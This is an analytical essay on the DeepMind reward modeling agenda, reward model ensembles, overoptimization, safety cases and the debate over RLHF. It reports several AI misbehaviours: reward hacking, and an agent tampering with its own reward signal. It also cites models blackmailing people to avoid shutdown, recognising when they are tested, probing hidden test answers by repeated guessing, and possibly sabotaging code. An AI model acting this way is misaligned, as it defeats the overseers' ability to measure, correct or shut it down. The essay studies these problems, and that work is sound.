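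In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, an early test with language models, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble of reward models that differed in the starting values of their final layer. Using the models' disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing at random, and the disagreement was only weakly related to the actual errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because they all came from a single pretrained language model.

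The next year, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried ensembles against reward hacking instead. David Krueger, a co-author of the 2018 agenda, worked on this paper too. They borrowed the "gold" reward model setup from the first overoptimization study and trained five small reward models on the gold model's labels with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the five scores. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

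$$R = \operatorname{mean}_i(R_i) - \lambda \cdot \operatorname{variance}_i(R_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The invented scores below show how the rules behave when $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
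| Bad answer that fools one model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

Training on the mean score would favor the answer that one model overrates over the good answer. The two cautious rules reject the overrated answer, but none of the rules rejects the answer that all five models overrate.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization when the software picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, even after the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. All three rules improved the final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones, though the mean did overoptimize with flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped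 it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality a lot.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Like Gleave and Irving, they suspected that sharing a pretrained model makes reward models too similar. To test this, they pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size.

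All 25 reward models scored about equally well on ordinary held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The human judgments didn't determine which features the models should reward in unfamiliar text, so what each model rewarded there depended partly on chance differences in pretraining.

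This made ensembles with varied pretraining more useful. On the summaries, responses picked by a single large reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretrained model and 90% for one that didn't. Reinforcement learning still found responses that fooled every kind of ensemble:

- Chatbots trained to be helpful put about half of their answers into list form. Only about 8% of the answers in the training data had that form, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them.
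- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, although the ones people had preferred were only slightly longer than the others.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy got shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which a summary can't get wrong if it doesn't mention them.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between models is a good sign of uncertainty for close calls but a poor one far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization pushes the policy toward those regions. The agenda had made a related point under inductive bias, noting that common neural networks extrapolate linearly, so their predicted reward goes toward infinity for extreme inputs. Averaging five such networks doesn't fix this if all five extrapolate upward.

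The two 2023 papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The more optimistic one flipped labels at random, and such mistakes probably affect each ensemble member a little differently. A consistent preference for longer responses among human judges affects every member in the same way, as would sycophancy in the data. An ensemble can guard against the errors of one reward model, but not against errors that come from the judges or from the way all the models generalize.

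Pretraining several large language models to get independent reward models is too expensive for most purposes, so later work has looked for cheaper versions. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three final layers, each producing its own score, and found that this did about as well as three complete models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that ensembles whose members had different LoRA adapters (small trained add-ons) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final layer. This fits the general pattern that more varied members give better protection.

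Google has used a method derived from reward model ensembles in a released model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage that used weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, along with rewards from running code and from correct answers to math problems. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model and is meant to be more reliable on unfamiliar text. But the merged model gives only one score, so it can't provide the disagreement between models that the agenda proposed using to estimate uncertainty.

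A later test of active learning gave better results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models. It used a small ensemble to predict the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction, then chose two responses for comparison. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. The labels came from a large language model, so the saving with human labelers is untested.

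The best methods in this study looked for pairs that might differ greatly in quality, and used the uncertainty to keep the search varied. The plainest reading of the 2018 suggestion is to pick the pairs that the ensemble is least sure about. Melikidze and colleagues included a method that always does this, and their own methods outperformed it. This may partly explain why Gleave and Irving saw no gain. The pipelines behind the open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 didn't use uncertainty and applied the same selection rule to every prompt.

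### Tested in simulated worlds: feedback on imagined behavior, and planning

The 2019 ReQueST experiments used programs in place of users, so they couldn't show whether people would understand videos of imagined behavior. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested this with paid contractors. Leike and Shane Legg were again coauthors.

The agent had to find and eat three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when it stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. The project had four stages:

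1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each and tried to stay safe. A neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action.
2. The software used this network to generate videos of imagined behavior. One contractor watched clips of them and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. A reward model learned from 500 of these sketches.
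3. The software searched for imagined behavior that the reward model scored very high or very low, and the contractor sketched 200 more curves.
4. The agent planned with both models. It imagined 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first half of the best one and planned again.

The feedback took 10 hours in total, compared with 160 for the exploration. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Rahtz and colleagues' method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, depending on the size of the arena. Contractors' mistakes caused all of its unsafe events during training.

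A second version of the arena tested reward tampering. The distance between two red blocks encoded the reward, so an agent that bumped into them changed its own reward. The standard agent barely learned the task. It pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. Only the planning agent could do the task. This supports the agenda's claim that an agent that plans with a learned reward model has less reason to interfere with its reward, although contractors had also marked down imagined behavior that came close to the blocks.

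The contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so on their own they would have taught the agent to walk up to one and stand there. The researchers had to add a hand-written bonus for eating. They also point out that the method needs people who can explore safely and recognize danger. People would get almost no warning before a robot dropped a porcelain cup on a stone floor, and future AI systems might tamper in ways that people can't recognize. For such tampering, the paper refers to amplification, debate and the 2018 agenda. It leaves real-world tasks such as robotics to future work.

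Language model developers can more easily get feedback on behavior that hasn't happened, because they can write the situation down, whereas a robot's developer needs a model of the physical world. *Alignment is not solved* gives an example from Anthropic. To stop models working as agents from acting against people's interests, such as by blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown, the team wrote training examples, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike says this misbehavior has been essentially absent from the company's tests since Claude Sonnet 4.5. He doesn't separate the effects of the three measures, so it is unknown how much the reward model's data contributed.

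### Adopted in pieces: hierarchical feedback and side-constraints

The paper proposed hierarchical feedback, in which one level of the reward model would train the part of the agent that makes long-term decisions and another would train the part that carries them out. OpenAI's book project came close to this, since its labelers judged summaries of short sections and summaries of whole books separately. But one model wrote both, and the purpose was to save reading time. Sparrow's separate reward models divide the judgment by topic, not by level. A language model can learn spelling and grammar from pretraining alone, so a separate low-level reward for them is less useful than it would have been in 2018.

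Two experiments support the paper's preference for side-constraints, which block an action, over penalties. In the Atari study, a small penalty did not deter the Seaquest agent. In the apple experiment, Rahtz and colleagues gave their standard agent a penalty of −1 for falling off the edge. Training failed to converge when they tried −5 and −10. A penalty can thus be too small to deter an agent or so large that training fails.

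The agenda proposed learning constraints from people's feedback and building them into the agent's training. Rahtz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a comparison with learned constraints would be invaluable, which suggests that nobody had yet made one in a comparable setting. Commercial AI products commonly use a simpler version outside the model, such as a filter that withholds certain answers or a rule that a coding agent must ask before running a command. These measures block unwanted behavior instead of penalizing it, but they don't change what the model has learned to pursue, so a blocked agent may still look for another route.

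### Grounds for trust

Even if reward modeling worked, its users would need evidence that a particular agent was aligned. Leike and colleagues discussed five ways to provide it: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

Testing has become routine, but checking a reward model against held-out feedback, as the paper recommended, is a weak test. The 25 reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study would all have passed it with similar scores, but the rewards they assigned differed more after training optimized a policy against one of them.

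Tests of the finished model have a different weakness, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic saw early signs of this, and Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team used white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to estimate how much this awareness distorted the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, they found a training dataset that was causing much of the awareness and removed the dataset. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that the effect is minor compared with the progress his team measured, but says he can't speak for other companies' models.

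So interpretability has a practical use, but a more modest one than Leike and colleagues hoped for. They wanted trust to rest on an understanding of the reward model. In Anthropic's example, researchers studied the policy instead, to check whether they could trust the results of another test.

The paper proposed splitting the policy into one part that writes a plan people can read and another that carries it out after the user approves. Some coding assistants now show a plan and wait for approval, though usually one model does both jobs. The paper also contrasted clean designs with training "a big blob of parameters end-to-end". Large language models are much closer to the latter, and DPO removed even the separation between reward model and policy.

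Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model has some property for every input in a defined range. In 2018, researchers had verified networks with over a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues thought that verifying practical reinforcement learning models might soon be possible. Four years later, InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many. Size is one obstacle. Another is that a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and the agenda was about goals that people can't write down. Leike and colleagues suggested learning that statement from people too, but acknowledged that the proof would then be only as good as the learned statement, and that a model trained to be easy to verify could exploit loopholes in the statement, which is a form of reward hacking. Formal checks have been more useful on a model's output, such as a mathematical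 proof, than on the model itself.

The paper described a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for deep learning. Later theory has done more to describe how reward modeling fails than to rule out failure. For example, a developer can use the 2026 result that extra labels help only very slowly to estimate roughly what more data will do, but the result gives no assurance about any particular model.

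### From safety certificates to safety cases

The most ambitious idea in this part of the paper was the safety certificate, an artifact that would convince a third party to trust an AI system. Leike and colleagues gave three examples: a score on a secret test held by a third party, evidence from interpretability, and a formal proof that a machine can check. With a certificate, a company could show regulators that it follows the rules and show competitors that it is acting responsibly, which might reduce the pressure to race. In a later talk, Leike (2019) put certificates on the same slide as the five routes to trust.

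In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and government institutes discussed a related format, the safety case, which engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long used. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Any of the three kinds of certificate could serve as evidence in one.

The main difference is that the agenda's certificate covered only the agent, while a safety case also covers everything around it. If a coding agent might sabotage its company's software, for example, its developer could argue that the agent doesn't try to, that it lacks the skill, or that reviewers and monitors would catch it. Only the first is a claim about alignment, so a developer can make a safety case for a model whose alignment is uncertain, which a certificate of alignment wouldn't allow. A safety case also holds only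 under its stated conditions, so a more capable model or a new use requires a new case.

A safety case would reassure competitors less than a formal proof. Anyone with the right software can check a proof without trusting the developer, but a safety case that rests on a company's own audits requires the reader to trust those audits. Leike calls Anthropic's audits very imperfect. A secret test held by an outside body would help, but the body would have to limit how often developers can submit, because Anthropic's research agents worked out hidden answers by submitting guesses. A regulator could also miss flaws in a long safety case, as with obfuscated arguments.

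## What an agenda paper can be credited with

For the 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues ran no experiments and proved only that a suitable reward function exists. Such a paper can still show what would follow from a premise before anyone knows whether the premise is true, as a conditional theorem does in mathematics.

Paul Christiano described a similar aim for iterated amplification in the comments under Vika's announcement of the agenda. He wrote that he had introduced the concept mostly as a tool for analysis, not as "flag planting". He thought people would quite likely train AI systems this way even if they never read his work, citing AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, as an example. The concept was useful to him because it ruled out a lot of possibilities and made his research more concrete.

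That is one way to credit a paper without experiments, but it relies on the author's word. Other contributions leave more evidence. Such a paper might make correct predictions, list the right problems, supply terms that people keep using, attract people and effort, or make an argument that later work can check.

### Predictions and problems

A prediction deserves credit if it could have turned out wrong and its authors didn't already know the answer. Many of the agenda's forecasts are hard to score because they are stated only as possibilities.

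Leike and colleagues thought imitation learning, in which an agent copies human behavior, was unlikely to compete with other strategies in the longer term, because experts would have to supply the data and even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. They were right that training on human judgments can take a model past its human examples, as the summarization experiments showed. But a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict human text, which is imitation on a huge scale, and nobody had to hire experts to write that text.

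The same passage suggested that agents trained by imitation might act as "research assistants" and help scale up other alignment work. This is close to OpenAI's plan of 2022 and Anthropic's experiments of 2026, although those agents had also gone through reinforcement learning. It may be the agenda's best forecast, though it was offered only as a possible benefit of a method the agenda didn't favor.

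Another forecast held up poorly. Leike and colleagues thought that a reward model might very rarely meet unfamiliar inputs if its training data covered ordinary language densely enough. But optimization pushed the chatbots of Eisenstein and colleagues toward list-form answers, which were rare in the training data, so the reward model still had to score unfamiliar text.

The agenda's warning that reward gaming was possibly the method's greatest weakness has held up well. But DeepMind researchers had already seen Atari agents exploit frozen reward models, so the warning deserves credit more as a correct reading of their own evidence than as foresight.

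A list of problems is useful if researchers later run into those problems and few important ones are missing. The agenda's list does fairly well on the first count, since developers did struggle with the amount of feedback, unfamiliar inputs and reward hacking. It does worse on the second because its five challenges mostly assume that the user's judgments are correct. Sycophancy comes from mistaken judgments, and Wei Dai had asked about the user's reliability in the same 2018 comment thread.

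To credit the paper, we should also be able to show that its list guided somebody's work. It clearly guided its authors, since Leike and Shane Legg worked on both studies of feedback on imagined behavior, and David Krueger worked on reward model ensembles. It is harder to tell whether the list guided anyone else, because researchers could have run into the same problems in practice without reading it.

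Leike and colleagues also asked two good questions about debate: whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when nobody can easily check the facts, and whether people can judge a debate between systems that are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Two years later, Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments, which bear directly on the first question. A list of questions like these can be useful even if the people who answer them never read it.

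### Words, citations and people

The agenda's most distinctive term is "recursive reward modeling". The OpenAI teams that worked on book summaries and CriticGPT used it, as did Christiano in 2023, but many of the people who used it had worked with Leike. By 2026 Leike was mostly writing about "scalable oversight", a term from an earlier paper, which used it for training an agent on sparse human feedback. The agenda took its distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering from earlier work by some of its authors.

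Citations are the usual evidence of influence, but a total from 2026 would largely measure the growth of RLHF research after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew many more researchers to it. A count up to the end of 2021 would be more informative, and a count of papers that cite the agenda for recursive reward modeling would be better still.

What the citing papers use the agenda for matters more. Seven works close to its subject give some idea:

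| Use of the agenda | Works |
|---|---|
| An aim or general idea, such as acting on the user's intentions | Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Recursive reward modeling, as a name for what a project is working toward | Wu and colleagues; McAleese and colleagues |
| A possible answer to tampering that people can't recognize | Rahtz and colleagues |
| The origin of RLHF for language models, and a claim about ethics | Lambert and colleagues |

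Most of these works take a goal or a name from the agenda and their training methods from elsewhere. The sample is small and favors closely related work, so a random sample would probably show looser connections.

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF for language models to the agenda. Of these citations, theirs gives the agenda the most credit and is the most doubtful. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that Alec Radford of OpenAI helped him build a prototype with language models in mid-2017, more than a year before the agenda came out. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

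Lambert and colleagues also quote the agenda's claim that its approach is agnostic about ethics, and they add that whoever builds an application has to specify the ethics and decide whose preferences count. They cite the agenda for stating clearly what the method leaves open. That is a contribution, but it adds to a citation count in the same way as a borrowed algorithm.

Evidence that a paper attracted effort would be people who changed direction because of it, or a project that wouldn't otherwise have happened. OpenAI's history offers little evidence of either. Christiano had planned to finish RLHF on language models in early 2018 and to have a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year, though both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. His team also began the work on having people use AI systems to solve parts of a task before he left OpenAI at the start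 of 2021 and Leike took over the team. Leike then co-authored the experiments with critiques and weak supervision. Leike's ideas clearly shaped that work, but it's hard to say that the paper had any effect beyond the influence he would have had in person.

### An argument that later work can check

The part of the agenda closest to a result is its argument by induction that every agent in the recursion is aligned if reward modeling works at each step and errors don't grow.

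This kind of argument deserves credit if its conclusion follows from its premises and researchers can test those premises separately. Later work tested several of them. Gao and colleagues tested a single step of reward modeling when they measured overoptimization. Contractors with critiques did not pick the correct program significantly more often, which counted against the argument's link between finding more flaws and reaching better verdicts. Without the argument, this would have been only a disappointing result for one product.

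The argument's weak point is its use of induction, which works for a property that passes intact from each case to the next. "This agent makes few mistakes" isn't such a property, because a few mistakes at one level can cause more at the next. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that errors don't grow, and nobody has measured whether they do across several levels with people judging. The agenda also doesn't define "sufficiently high" accuracy, so a single experiment can neither refute the argument nor establish its premises.

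Still, this credit doesn't depend on whether the recursion works. If it fails, researchers will be able to say which premise was false.

### Three other agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is the nearest comparison. It describes practical safety problems without committing to one solution. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it had already discussed many of their challenges, including safe exploration, distributional shift, side effects and reward hacking. It is a better list of problems than the DeepMind agenda and a better source of terms, since developers in 2026 still say "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight". The DeepMind agenda adds an account of how solutions to the problems might fit together, so it makes more claims that could be wrong.

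The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agent foundations agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, concerns the mathematics of ideal agents. One of its topics is an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Leike and colleagues noted some progress on the agenda but found that some of its questions had turned out to be quite difficult. They thought that even complete answers would leave a gap between theory and practice, and that the answers were best understood as "intuition pumps". The agent foundations agenda doesn't depend on any particular kind of machine learning, whereas the DeepMind agenda assumed deep reinforcement learning agents, an assumption that language models overtook within a few years. But that assumption also let engineers try parts of the DeepMind agenda right away.

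In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment project, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team first aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided such a system's work into two kinds. Some of it resembles ordinary machine learning engineering, such as running experiments and looking at the results. The rest is specific to alignment, such as working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

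Because the goal had a deadline, its failure was public. According to Prometheus Root's *Jan Leike*, an unsigned profile, OpenAI dissolved the team within days of Leike's resignation, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic two weeks later to work on much the same questions. The project's end is therefore strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities but very weak evidence about whether automated alignment research is possible. The DeepMind agenda made no promises about people, money or time that could be broken, but it also gave readers no date for checking what had come of it.

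### The dispute over whether spreading RLHF helped

A paper deserves credit for attracting effort only if the effort did some good, and people who care about AI safety disagree about whether RLHF did. Critics say it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. They also say it hides a model's faults from people who might otherwise fix the causes.

Christiano defended the RLHF research he did between 2017 and 2020. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with that approach. He wanted to remove that obstacle. He argued that people can't work productively on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution, and that debate and recursive reward modeling use the same technical parts as that solution.

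He replied to the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable, and that safety researchers are a small part of the field. His wild guess was that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. On the concern that RLHF hides faults, he pointed out that researchers can still train models without it, or with a deliberately weak overseer, and study what goes wrong. He also argued that without RLHF, developers would have found cruder ways to hide the same faults.

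He didn't defend all work on RLHF. He wrote that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and that researchers need to argue that their work addresses an important failure.

In the longest exchange in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that affected AI research on a scale comparable to $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy public access mattered much more than RLHF, and that a model trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

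Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano readily accepted that figure. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are guesses, and they differ by less than the tone of the argument suggests. The critic also worried that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder.

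The commenters did look for evidence. OpenAI had released a version of GPT-3.5 trained by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. But another commenter noted that the imitation version had been trained on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. So the comparison is between two ways of using human judgments and can't show what a model would be like without them. The critic's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved badly in public in early 2023. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but poor training data could also explain its behavior.

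Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters in most of science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply answers the logic of the argument but does not do that weighing.

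Later events support half of Christiano's defense, since researchers did use RLHF to build the experiments he hoped it would make possible, including the book summaries and CriticGPT. The other half depends on those experiments leading to methods that work on tasks people can't judge, and so far they haven't. The objection Christiano found most compelling was that the follow-up work to RLHF did poorly with models the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and done something else in the meantime.

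Most of this dispute is about OpenAI's engineering. If the DeepMind agenda did little to start that work, it deserves little of the praise or blame for it.

### Why the outcome was so uneven

Reward modeling became standard practice, but nobody has fully tested recursive reward modeling. People have offered or implied at least seven explanations for this difference, and each leads to a different expectation.

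| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| The adopted part paid commercially. | Companies develop the recursion once it improves a product. |
| Models were too weak to assist. | People's verdicts become more accurate as assistants improve. |
| Unaided judgment was good enough. | Developers turn to the recursion when they can no longer review a model's work. |
| Human studies were noisy and costly. | Clear results appear when a model takes the judge's place. |
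| Verifiable rewards eased the pressure. | Work on the recursion slows after 2024. |
| The idea continued under other names. | Later projects meet the conditions for a full test without using the term. |
| The idea fails. | Verdicts stay inaccurate, or errors grow, however good the assistants are. |

Verifiable rewards drew wide attention only in January 2025, more than six years after the agenda and several months after the inconclusive CriticGPT test, so they cannot be the main cause. They may have diverted effort since then, but Anthropic's oversight team still spent much of 2025 on tasks without clear answers.

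Recursive reward modeling partly continued under other names. Methods based on critiques, rubrics and auditing agents use one model to help evaluate another. But many of these systems removed the person whose judgment the recursion was supposed to strengthen. None of the experiments discussed above met all the conditions for a full test of the idea.

Money explains why companies adopted RLHF, and probably why so little effort went into the rest of the agenda. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Lack of money can't be the only reason for the limited progress, though, because teams at OpenAI and Anthropic worked on scalable oversight and got inconclusive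 results.

Noise and cost were obstacles. The sandwiching study had five participants per task, and CriticGPT's developers couldn't afford the experiment they most wanted. But in Anthropic's April 2026 study, a small model replaced the person, and giving it critiques from the stronger model still closed less than a quarter of the gap. If unreliable people were the main obstacle, critiques should have helped more there. This evidence isn't conclusive, because such a small model may not understand a good critique.

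The explanation that people could still judge well enough has more support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. He says a model's help is useful for long transcripts because there is so much to read, not because the work is fundamentally beyond people. Leike told Transformer in early 2026 that alignment research was still "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. That also fits his 2019 plan to put off the recursion until his team needed it.

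Unaided human judgment was good enough to train a chatbot that customers liked, so developers could postpone recursive reward modeling. But labelers were already missing errors that OpenAI's critic model could find.

It's harder to tell whether models were too weak or the idea fails, because either would explain disappointing results so far. Christiano expected debate and task decomposition to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and later said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. Hubinger thinks models may only now be capable enough for scalable oversight to start working. But the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it reports didn't shrink as models grew. In 2025, Anthropic's much stronger models also brought little progress on tasks without clear answers, although Leike suspects that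 his team chose the wrong tasks.

Another argument is that the idea fails in principle. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the objection that RLHF, amplification and debate all reward whatever a person finds convincing, whether or not it's true. The same could apply to a critic that people train by rewarding critiques they like. If so, stronger assistants wouldn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate, because they would also be better at persuading people of falsehoods.

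One fairly cheap experiment could distinguish these two explanations. Researchers could repeat the CriticGPT test, in which contractors choose between a correct and an incorrect program, with critics of several strengths. The model that writes the programs would have to improve along with the critic, as it would in training. If the contractors' choices become more accurate as both models improve, the problem was a weak critic. If accuracy stays flat or falls, that would be evidence against the recursion, at least for code.

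The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a line of research while its central idea is still in doubt. In his account, supporters of a research programme protect its core by adjusting the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

By this test, plain reward modeling has been progressive, though partly in an awkward way. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-$n$ selection correctly predicted new results far beyond the range they had used to choose it, but those results were about how optimization against a reward model goes wrong.

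The recursion looks weaker. Its goal shrank from superhuman agents in 2018 to supervising alignment research in 2022, and the 2026 experiments moved to tasks with hidden correct answers. Lakatos would have considered this a warning sign, but each change also made the goal easier to test. He thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, since some recover, provided its supporters keep an honest public record of how it is doing. For the recursion, that record would have to include error rates at more than one level, with people judging.
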